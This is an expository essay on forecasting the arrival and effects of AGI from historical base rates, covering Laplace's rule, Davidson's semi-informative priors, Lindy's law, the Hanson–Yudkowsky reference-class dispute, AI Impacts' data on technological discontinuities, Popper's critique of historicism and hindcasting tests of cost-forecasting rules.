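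Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have now worked for 70 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another failure next year at 71/72. If that year also fails, the chance of failure in the following year is 72/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each number except the first and the last cancels. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

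*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows that a forecaster applying Laplace's rule of succession in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure would have been 83% if the forecaster had counted in two-year steps, and 99% in months. Few people would give an ambitious research project an even chance of succeeding in its first year, so the rule starts far too high. Seventy years of failure have brought the estimate down to a figure that looks modest, but it is still too high because of where it started.

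### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy is to replace Laplace's starting point with one based on past technologies. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived, then asks what that person should believe. A prior is a probability held before considering further evidence. He calls his priors semi-informative because they use a little history but no details about how AI works.

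The method has four inputs. The forecaster chooses the date when serious work began, and then a unit of effort, such as a calendar year. Next comes the chance of success in the first unit, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. The last input controls how quickly failures lower that chance. At the setting Davidson prefers, a first-year chance of 1 in N implies that, after n years of failure,

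chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, meaning a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. That implies a 25% chance of success within a century of starting. After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. Choosing N = 300 is equivalent to applying Laplace's rule as if researchers had already failed for 298 years before 1956.

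Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. The last column below updates his values to 70 years of failure.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12.3% |
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |
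| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Ambitious technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |

Davidson considers the first class, research goals, the most relevant. It contains the eleven successes but leaves out the failures, which his conservative estimate tries to correct for. The class of conjectures has the best data of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class of transformative developments has perhaps two members, and neither may have been as large a change as AGI would be.

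The last class works as a check on the method because it stops a forecaster from making a special rule for AI. If researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, a method that implied several would arrive within a decade would give all of them, including AGI, too high a probability.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak, and prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-year chance. Using 1/300 for that chance, calendar years as trials and the failures up to 2020, he gets a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then counts each fixed percentage increase in total research time, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, as one trial instead. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. The central estimate rises to 8% with research time and 15% with computing power.

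His final estimate gives each of these three methods a weight of 30%, assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failures so far. This gives about an 8% chance that AGI arrives by 2036, and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% for 2036. He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

Seventy years of failure lower this forecast's yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Davidson concludes that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. People whose main reason for doubt is the decades of failure are therefore relying on much weaker evidence than they think.

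In the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, a critic objects that AI research had no clear first trial, so nobody could sensibly give one a probability. Davidson had already answered part of this objection by comparing his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two models gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of each other. But they agree only because the second model treats the number of remaining steps as unknown, and most people would like to know that number.

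The method doesn't account for how capable AI is today. Davidson wrote in 2021 that this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. The model gives the same 2.6% whether AI systems can barely write a paragraph or can finish two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and a lot of that is available by late 2026.

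### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's May 2026 blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, uses a similar argument to defend the trend in AI's abilities. It replies to people who say that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Alexander agrees with them, but gives examples of forecasters who expected the bend too soon, as those who predicted a peak in world oil output did. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power.

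Like Sandberg and colleagues, Alexander would rather work from the causes of a trend. He recommends Lindy's law, on which a trend lasts about as long again as it already has, only to people who know nothing about those causes. Suppose a trend lasts T years in total, and an observer comes across it at a random moment, after t years. The fraction t ÷ T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which means that the fraction is greater than t ÷ (t + s). So

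chance that the trend ends within s years = 1 − t ÷ (t + s) = s ÷ (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so "as long again" is the median, not the average as Alexander says. The average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. Other starting dates are just as easy to defend.

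| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the founding of the field | 70 years | 3% |
| 2019, the start of rapid scaling | 7 years | 22% |
| Late 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |

Choosing between these dates requires an opinion about the causes of AI progress, but the law was supposed to help people who know nothing about those causes. Someone who thinks that training models to reason began a different process should start from 2024 and be much less confident that the process will last.

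Lindy's law also doesn't predict what happens when a trend ends. Alexander describes it as predicting when a trend "changes shape", which could mean faster growth, as happened with METR's time horizons after 2024. The law therefore gives only weak support to either side in the dispute about a plateau.

Laplace's rule and Lindy's law are almost the same formula. After 70 years without AGI, Lindy's law gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, and Laplace's rule gives 12.3%. The same arithmetic can be applied to AI's progress, so a forecaster who starts from 1956 should expect AI to keep improving for decades without reaching AGI. That can happen only if the distance to AGI is very large compared with the progress AI makes in a year. Sceptics tend to apply the arithmetic to the absence of AGI, while people who expect AGI soon apply it to AI's progress.

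The assumption that observers arrive at a random moment is doubtful too. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that far more people ask when AGI will come as it gets closer. If their number doubles every five years, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last five years before it arrives. This argument would shorten every forecast that relies on the assumption. But people asking about nuclear fusion during a surge of interest in the 1970s could have used the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that fusion power was imminent.

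### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute over which past cases are comparable to AI began in 2008 between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who warns of catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself so fast that it would outpace the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, as it had after the invention of farming and again with industry. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published their exchanges as a book.

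In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that most innovations, including fire, writing and computers, leave the basic rate of growth unchanged, and that only a few exceedingly rare ones start a new era. His forecast therefore depends on classing machine intelligence with farming, whereas most people would class it with computers.

A blogger called taw chose a third class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and reported that none of them had ever come true. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He wrote that he could just as well group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, which would imply that anyone expecting business as usual will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled one of these cases.

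Yudkowsky accepts base rates where the evidence for them is good. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they usually finished, they answered correctly. In cases like this, the forecaster has many past cases, and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. Farming, industry and AI fall far short of both conditions, so he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

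Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with his projection, and had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought outside and inside views differ only by degree. An outside view uses concepts close to the surface of events, such as growth rates, while an inside view uses concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" and longer chains of inference. He asked how well other people had predicted anything with the inside view's concepts. The question is fair, because if Yudkowsky drops the analogy, his theory has no more of a track record than Hanson's.

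The accusation of picking a convenient class of past cases applies to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. In the same discussion, Hanson took past meetings between human societies as the obvious guide to meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extend the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advances, since Hanson used similar reasoning to argue that AI systems would trade with people. Yudkowsky's own class contains only two events, the origin of life and the origin of human design, and he already expected an enormous change when he chose them.

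### What people mean by the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks the term "outside view" misleads people. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he writes that it originally meant forecasting from a reference class, and that this method has good evidence behind it. He has also heard people use the term for other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for one's own bias and simply feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He has heard one forecasting model, by Ajeya Cotra, called both an outside view and an inside view.

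Kokotajlo objects that weaker methods gain credibility by sharing the name "outside view" with reference-class forecasting. He guesses that only about a fifth of the people who use the phrase have a reference class in mind. He wants forecasters to name their method, so that someone who says "on the outside view, AGI is unlikely" has to add whether this comes from a dataset or a hunch. He also separates analogies from reference classes, because an analogy can rest on a single loosely similar case. By that standard, comparing AI with electricity or with a new intelligent species is an analogy.

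A reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", yet no one proposes banning them. Another reader kept using the two terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. The reviewer's milder version of the proposal was to ask people what they mean, which Kokotajlo called sensible, though he stood by his own. The milder version keeps most of the benefit.

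### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how suddenly AI would change. The research group AI Impacts has tried to build a dataset on this question by collecting cases in which a technology jumped ahead of its earlier trend. It measures each jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

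AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress, and 15 had a jump of at least a century's worth. In many cases the earlier trend was too irregular for the researchers to be sure that the jump was a departure from it. When they counted only clear departures, they found 14 jumps of a century or more, in 12 of the 38 trends, and traced them to ten events.

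Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message. Other famous advances produced no such jump. Penicillin didn't produce one in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current era of AI, didn't produce one either, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

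AI Impacts acknowledges that its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share they found is a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey in which 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, had a big jump. If only a third of those would pass a stricter test, as its author supposes, the share falls to 8%.

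The size of a jump also depends on the curve that the researcher expected. British warships had 11 jumps in tonnage between 1637 and 1876 if AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years' progress if it assumed a hyperbola. The survey also gives several base rates. About 32% of the trends had a large, clear jump at some point, but only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. Each trend averaged one per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 1% in any given decade. A forecaster can make a sudden leap in AI seem likely by quoting the 32% figure, or unlikely by quoting the rate per decade.

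The question has practical importance for AI companies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, which relies on general ability not making large jumps while computing power and research effort increase gradually. If that holds, engineers can test their safety methods on each model before building a much stronger one. The survey supports this assumption only indirectly, because AI Impacts measured progress over calendar time, and the plan allows for very fast progress by that measure. Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between progress over time and progress relative to effort. The Manhattan Project was itself a sudden and enormous increase in effort, so a jump that looks large over a few years may be smaller relative to what governments spent.

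### Can forecasters choose a class fairly?

One remedy is to choose the reference class before looking at the answer. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, written on a mailing list in 2005, Yudkowsky said that someone who has already posed the question, and perhaps has an answer in mind, will pick cases that support that answer. He thought a real outside view comes from looking up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. Choosing the class early works well for questions that come up repeatedly, such as whether the next AI model will stay on a trend. It helps little in forecasting the date of AGI, because anyone who has followed the debate already knows which classes favour an early date and which a late one.

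Averaging over several reference classes reduces the damage from one bad choice. *Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) recommends this for hard questions, followed by an adjustment for what the forecaster knows about the particular case. The average still depends on how finely the forecaster divides the classes, just as probabilities in the classical theory depend on how the equally possible cases are divided. Suppose one class gives AGI a chance of 0% and another gives it 40%, for an average of 20%. If the forecaster splits the first into failed AI predictions, failed prophecies and failed technological promises, the average drops to 10%, although nobody has learned anything new.

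Davidson's version is better because the weights change with the record. Suppose Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 and Davidson's 1/300 have equal weight in 1956. The first implies a 1.4% chance of 70 years without AGI, and the second an 81% chance. After those 70 years, Laplace's rule keeps less than 2% of the weight, and the combined chance of AGI within the next ten years is 2.8%. But the record does little to distinguish between moderate options. A first-year chance of 1/1000 implies a 93% chance of 70 years without AGI, compared with 81% for 1/300, so choosing between them remains a matter of judgement. That choice changes the ten-year forecast almost threefold, from 2.6% with 1/300 to 0.9% with 1/1000.

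The third remedy, weighting each class by how closely its causes resemble those of AI, has the strongest case. Muehlhauser argues that reference classes work best when their members share a causal structure with the new case. This weighting would give less weight to taw's class of prophecies, since failed religious prophecies are not evidence of what computers can do. People who compare AI to a new species would also have to say which cause the two share. Modern humans, for example, competed with Neanderthals for food and land, and had goals of their own. Researchers can study AI systems to investigate whether they will have goals that conflict with ours.

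Weighting past cases by their causes requires an inside view, meaning an argument about how AI works, so history alone can't settle the matter. That is a drawback for people who distrust such arguments, but it turns the dispute into questions that can be answered. For example, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years and 15% when he counted computing power. The choice between them depends on whether elapsed time or computing power does more to drive progress in AI, which researchers can test on AI's own record.

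## Can history support predictions at all?

Giving most weight to past cases that share AI's causes helps only if those causes keep working as they did before. The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could count on this over long stretches of history. He argued this in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its future. He had Marxism mainly in mind, and he dedicated the book to the victims of fascists and communists who believed in such laws.

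Popper accepted some forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). For example, an economist can predict that if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody punishes illegal traders, a black market will develop. Astronomers can predict an eclipse outright only because empty space isolates the solar system and its motions repeat, whereas Popper thought modern society was neither isolated nor repetitive.

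### Trends and laws

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of a prediction based on a law. If someone hangs two pounds on a thread that can carry one pound, we can predict that it will break. The prediction combines a general law about such threads with the facts about this one. A trend, by contrast, is only a record of what happened at a particular time and place, and it lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Marx saw a trend towards ever more factories and machinery, but Popper would not have expected it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

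Von Foerster's population curve failed in this way when people chose to have fewer children.

Popper drew the line between trends and laws too sharply, because laws also hold only under certain conditions. A spring stretches in proportion to the load only until the load bends it out of shape. Engineers still rely on the rule because they have measured where it fails. In practice, laws and trends differ in how well people know the conditions under which they hold, and researchers know those conditions fairly well for some trends. The philosopher Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist, or that people could not discover them.

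Popper's most useful advice to forecasters is to try to imagine what would make their favourite trend disappear, which he thought historicists were unable to do. *METR Time Horizons* does this by predicting that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Writing that a trend will continue "unless something stops it" does not count, because that is true of every trend.

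### A process that happens only once

Popper argued that scientists must test any law on new cases, and human history as a whole provides only one case. Biologists can predict that a caterpillar will turn into a butterfly because they have seen many caterpillars do so, but someone who had watched only a single caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict it.

The objection is strong against claims about the whole world economy. Roodman's hyperbola describes one economy with one history, and three or so long waves in world output are too few to test a cycle. But many smaller processes repeat. Popper accepted that historians might foresee the rise of new tyrannies to a limited degree by studying earlier ones. Thousands of American factory owners switched to electric motors, so David and Wright could compare industries. Thousands of firms are now adopting AI, so researchers can study early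 adopters to learn what later ones are likely to go through.

Scientists can also forecast something unique if its parts obey laws tested elsewhere. Climate scientists have only one planet to study, and it has never warmed under these conditions before. They rely on laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and make their forecasts conditional on future emissions. The nearest equivalent in AI is the scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls by a roughly constant percentage each time training computation increases tenfold. Engineers can therefore estimate a larger model's error before they train it. But nobody has a comparably tested rule for predicting job losses or economic growth from this error.

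### New knowledge

Popper thought that his third argument actually refuted historicism, whereas the others only showed that it was a poor method. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
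3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

The first step in Popper's argument, that new knowledge shapes history, is hard to dispute for the past. But he needs it to hold in the future too, so he has to extend a trend himself. This hardly matters for AI, because a forecast that AI will transform society already assumes that new knowledge will shape history.

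Popper called the second step the decisive one. The blogger naimisha_forest illustrates it with the internet in *Can we predict the future course of history?* If somebody in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If a computer worked out today what it would discover tomorrow, it would have made the discovery today.

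This is a good argument against predicting what a discovery will contain, but a much weaker one against predicting that somebody will make a discovery or how fast a field will advance. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Chip engineers in the 1970s could reasonably expect the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling, although they did not know which designs would make this possible.

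Extending a past trend fails when a single discovery changes the pace of progress. A forecaster in 2023 who extended the trend in METR's time horizons would have missed the faster growth that came with reasoning models.

The third step does not follow from the first two, because knowledge can strongly influence history and still leave parts of it predictable. For example, the number of 50-year-olds in the world in 2060 cannot exceed the number of people born in 2010. Popper acknowledged this when he wrote that his argument rules out prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. This exception is little help in forecasting AGI, whose date depends heavily on things nobody knows yet, but it is more useful for predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt existing AI models.

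### Do historians already use laws?

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that historians rely on general laws all the time, mostly without stating them. A historian might say that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought had ruined them and California offered a better living. This explains the migration only if people tend to move to places where they can live better. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction have the same structure, since in both cases a law and conditions imply an event, so anyone who had known the law and the conditions in advance could have predicted the migration.

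Popper held a similar view of explanation, but he thought that the laws historians use are mostly trivial. The philosopher William Dray objected in 1957 that they may not be laws at all. A historian might say that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies had harmed France. Other kings harmed their countries and stayed popular, so a law that guaranteed the result would need so many details about Louis that it applied to nobody else.

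Both criticisms apply to a typical law about AI, that employers tend to replace workers with machines that do the same job more cheaply. This law is probably true, and it supports a forecast of some automation. But forecasting a date or a number also requires knowing what the machines will cost, how well they will work, and what customers and regulators will accept.

*In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, a reply to his critique, recommends looking for local or middle-range laws and finding out where they stop holding. For example, a law about electrification might apply to factories whose owners already had working steam engines, but not to a software company, which has no engines to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when limited to organisations that must reorganise their work before AI is much use to them.

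### Turchin's cycles

Peter Turchin, who trained as a biologist, has tried to find laws of history and test them mathematically, in a field he calls cliodynamics. According to naimisha_forest, he distinguishes scientific prediction from prophecy much as Popper did, and uses predictions mainly to find out which theories are wrong.

Turchin's best-known theory is about farming societies. As population grows, land becomes scarce, so wages fall and rents rise. Landowners prosper and multiply until they outnumber the available positions of power. They fight one another while the state runs out of money. War and disorder then reduce the population, wages recover, and the cycle starts again. Turchin thinks a full cycle takes two or three centuries.

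In 2006 Turchin and Korotayev tested part of this theory on records from England, China and the Roman Empire. They used half of a record to fit equations linking population to internal war, then used the equations to predict the other half. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because an equation that only fits chance patterns in one half will usually fail on the other. The results supported the theory, and war tended to peak after population did.

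Historians have raised serious objections to the data behind work of this kind. Chinese population figures come largely from tax registers. The registered population fell from about 56 million in AD 157 to about 16 million in 280, after the Han dynasty collapsed, but a weak government also registers fewer households. War could therefore have reduced the count far more than it reduced the population, producing the same pattern the theory predicts. In 2021, Turchin and his co-authors retracted a *Nature* paper on religion and the growth of large societies after critics showed that they had treated missing evidence of a belief as evidence that nobody held it. The historian Robert Darnton made a broader objection in 2012, telling *Nature* that most historians had stopped believing in general laws after a century of failed grand theories.

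Turchin and Korotayev also knew how the whole period had turned out when they chose their theory, even though they withheld half of the data. A forecast about the future avoids this problem. In 2010, Turchin warned that political instability was likely to grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. He and Korotayev reported in 2020 that riots and anti-government demonstrations had risen sharply in the US, Britain and several other countries.

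This was a success, but it covered only one decade, and the countries had all just been through the same financial crisis. Turchin's case also drew on a 50-year cycle in American political violence, which had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 but not around 1820. Those three peaks are no stronger evidence than there is for the long waves. His other evidence included stagnant wages and growing competition for elite jobs, which would be reasons to expect trouble even without a cycle.

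### Are we at the start of an AI revolution?

In 1965, the philosopher Arthur Danto raised a problem that better data cannot solve. Historians constantly describe events in terms of what came later. For example, they say that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but nobody could have known then that the war would last thirty years. Danto imagined a perfect chronicler who records everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years' War had begun.

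"The start of the Industrial Revolution" is the same kind of description. When Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill in 1771, an observer could see a new factory with unusual machines. The mill's opening became the start of a revolution because of what thousands of other people did over the next eighty years. The claim that we are at the start of an AI revolution is also a forecast, though it is phrased as an observation. Evidence about how many people use AI and how well it works can make the forecast more likely, but the claim will become true or false only later. Sceptics are also making forecasts when they say that AI is a bubble, or that progress has passed its inflection point.

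People sometimes recognise a turning point when it happens. Newspapers announced the "atomic age" within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, and they were right that nuclear weapons would change international politics. But many people in the 1940s and 1950s also wrongly expected atomic cars and electricity almost too cheap to charge for.

W. H. Walsh, a British philosopher of history, used the term "colligation" for the way historians group events under one label. His best-known example is Hitler's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936, which is easier to understand as one step in a policy of German expansion. Such a grouping can be more or less helpful, but historians cannot check it the way they check a date.

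The term "AI revolution" currently covers chatbots, image recognition, drug research and the building of data centres. Perez groups all of this with computers, while others call it a sixth wave. Two people could agree about everything that will happen in the next 20 years and still disagree about whether it counts as a revolution. A testable forecast should therefore name specific events, such as American output per hour growing by more than 4% a year for five years in a row before 2040.

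### How to test an analogy

Most people who call AI a revolution are comparing it with an earlier one. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, showed in the 1960s how to judge such comparisons. She separated the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. An analogy is strong if the similarities include whatever caused the outcome in the old case, and weak if an important cause is missing from the new one. Paul Bartha developed a fuller theory in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), where he also asks people to state that causal connection explicitly before they draw conclusions about the new case.

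One argument is that only a few countries will control advanced AI because only a few have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Both technologies frightened the scientists who created them, but this similarity is irrelevant here because the fear did not slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The table lists four causes that probably slowed the spread.

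| What slowed the spread of nuclear weapons | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Each country needed its own enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make | Partly. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make |
| A country that stole a design still lacked the material | No. A copy of a finished model works as well as the original |
| Large plants and test explosions were hard to hide | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but the work they do is not |
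| Weapons-grade material had few civilian uses | No. Businesses use the same models that an army might want |

The analogy somewhat supports the idea that only a few countries and companies will train the strongest models, as long as training needs so many advanced chips. It barely supports the idea that only a few will be able to use them, because anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it on far fewer chips. This matters for arms control because inspectors can count warheads but have no equivalent way to count copies.

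### Kurzweil and historicism

Several writers have applied Popper's critique to predictions about AI. Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, finds historicism in these predictions and discusses Kurzweil as an example. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks made the same charge in 2020 against Kurzweil and others, calling their models inadequate to support their conclusions.

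Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns is easy to criticize because it covers the whole history of the universe and he calls its outcome our "destiny". That history has happened only once, so nobody can test the law on another case. Kurzweil can fairly reply that computers kept improving for decades as he expected, but this is very little evidence for the rest of the law.

Snooks's alternative has a similar weakness. According to *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the book containing Snooks's chapter, Snooks claims to have found that the true long-run trend of history is exponential, not hyperbolic. He may have measured the trend more carefully, but it still comes from a single history, and whether it continues depends on conditions that could change.

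*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places such forecasts on the border between prophecy and what Popper called technological prediction, which tells people what would follow if they took certain steps. "If engineers build an AI that can improve itself, it will soon overtake us" is a technological prediction, though it might be wrong. "This will happen in the 2040s" is a prophecy unless the forecaster can say why engineers will succeed by then. Fisher and Severini quote the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that people could be more certain of the outcome than of the technical processes that would lead to it, whereas Popper would have said the reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version is easier to defend because it applies only if current technological trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

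### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas an eclipse will happen whatever astronomers publish. Popper named this influence the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that set off the events it foretold. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. McDonough notes that capitalists learned about the weaknesses of their system from Marx's books, so they could make changes that prevented the revolution he predicted.

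The semiconductor industry shows how a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint plans setting out what their suppliers had to achieve, and by when, for the number of transistors on a chip to keep rising at the usual pace. Companies and suppliers planned for that pace, which helped to produce it. The trend was therefore partly a target, and it depended on companies continuing to believe in it and pay for it.

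Belief in AGI could work in a similar way through competition. Suppose a company estimates the harm from AGI at 100 and the benefit of being first at 10, in the same units. If holding back makes it 20 percentage points less likely that anybody builds AGI, the company loses the 10 but avoids an expected harm of 20, so it should hold back. But if its managers think AGI is inevitable, they will put that reduction at zero and race however large the harm is. Rivals who see this become more confident that AGI is coming and spend more as well. Believing that AGI is merely likely does not have this effect, because restraint could still lower the chance that it is built.

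A false belief can start a race. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German project was far behind, but the American one continued.

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This probably overstates the effect of belief. Governments and companies have believed in fusion power for decades, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Belief attracts money and talent, but these can hasten success only if the project can succeed at all.

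Historical analogies can also attract investment. *Using History to Think About Generative AI* (2024), a post on a business-history blog, points out that by telling investors it is building a general-purpose technology, a company explains in advance why profits will take a long time. Sceptics use the same history of slow diffusion to argue that AI companies are overpromising.

Forecasts of disaster are especially hard to check afterwards. If warnings about AI persuade governments to impose strict safety rules and no disaster follows, the rules may have prevented one or the warnings may have been wrong. Forecasters should therefore say in advance what they expect to happen with and without such rules.

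### Which claims about AI survive?

Popper's objections affect forecasters on every side of the AI debate.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Humans and machines will merge in the 2040s because technology accelerates by a law | No. It treats a trend as a law and names no condition that would stop it |
| AI will take decades to matter because electricity did | Not as a general rule. It may hold for organisations that have to rebuild their work around AI |
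| AI progress will soon level off because every exponential does | Only in part. Growth must level off eventually, but "soon" requires a known limit |
| If AI can replace people in almost all work, including research, growth could exceed 30% a year | Yes, as a conditional prediction. Economists can dispute the model and test parts of it |
| The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8% | Yes, as an estimate with stated assumptions, though a single outcome can hardly prove it wrong |

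A forecaster can defend almost any claim by adding conditions, but each condition makes the claim less useful to people making decisions. A government planning for the 2030s needs to know how likely AI is to replace most workers, as well as what would happen if it did. Davidson's report on growth estimates both the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives this century and the chance that explosive growth then follows. Popper's argument about new knowledge applies almost entirely to the first estimate, which depends on discoveries that nobody has made. The second depends more on economics, where researchers can at least study how earlier kinds of automation affected growth.

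## How accurate have forecasts from historical patterns been?

Popper argued from logic that nobody can predict the long-range course of history. The accuracy of past forecasts is separate evidence, and researchers have systematically scored several kinds of forecast. Most of these studies concern narrow questions, such as what a solar panel will cost in ten years or whether a railway will go over budget.

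### Extending the cost of a technology

The largest tests use hindcasting, in which researchers fit a rule only to data from before a chosen past date and compare its predictions with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) hindcast the unit costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

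They compared six rules. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. The other four used annual production, combined two of these ideas, or applied Wright's law with a delay.

Of the rules for forecasting technology costs that Nagy and colleagues tested, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule by William Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the rule. The predictability of some technologies' costs differed from the average by about ten times as much as the rules differed from one another.

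Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year while its total past production grows 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Cost then falls about 20% with each doubling, and both laws make the same forecast. If that growth slows to 18% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall only about 5% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. The data include few technologies whose production dropped, so they cannot show which law forecasts better after a sharp slowdown.

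*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. So when two trend forecasts agree, the second may add little evidence.

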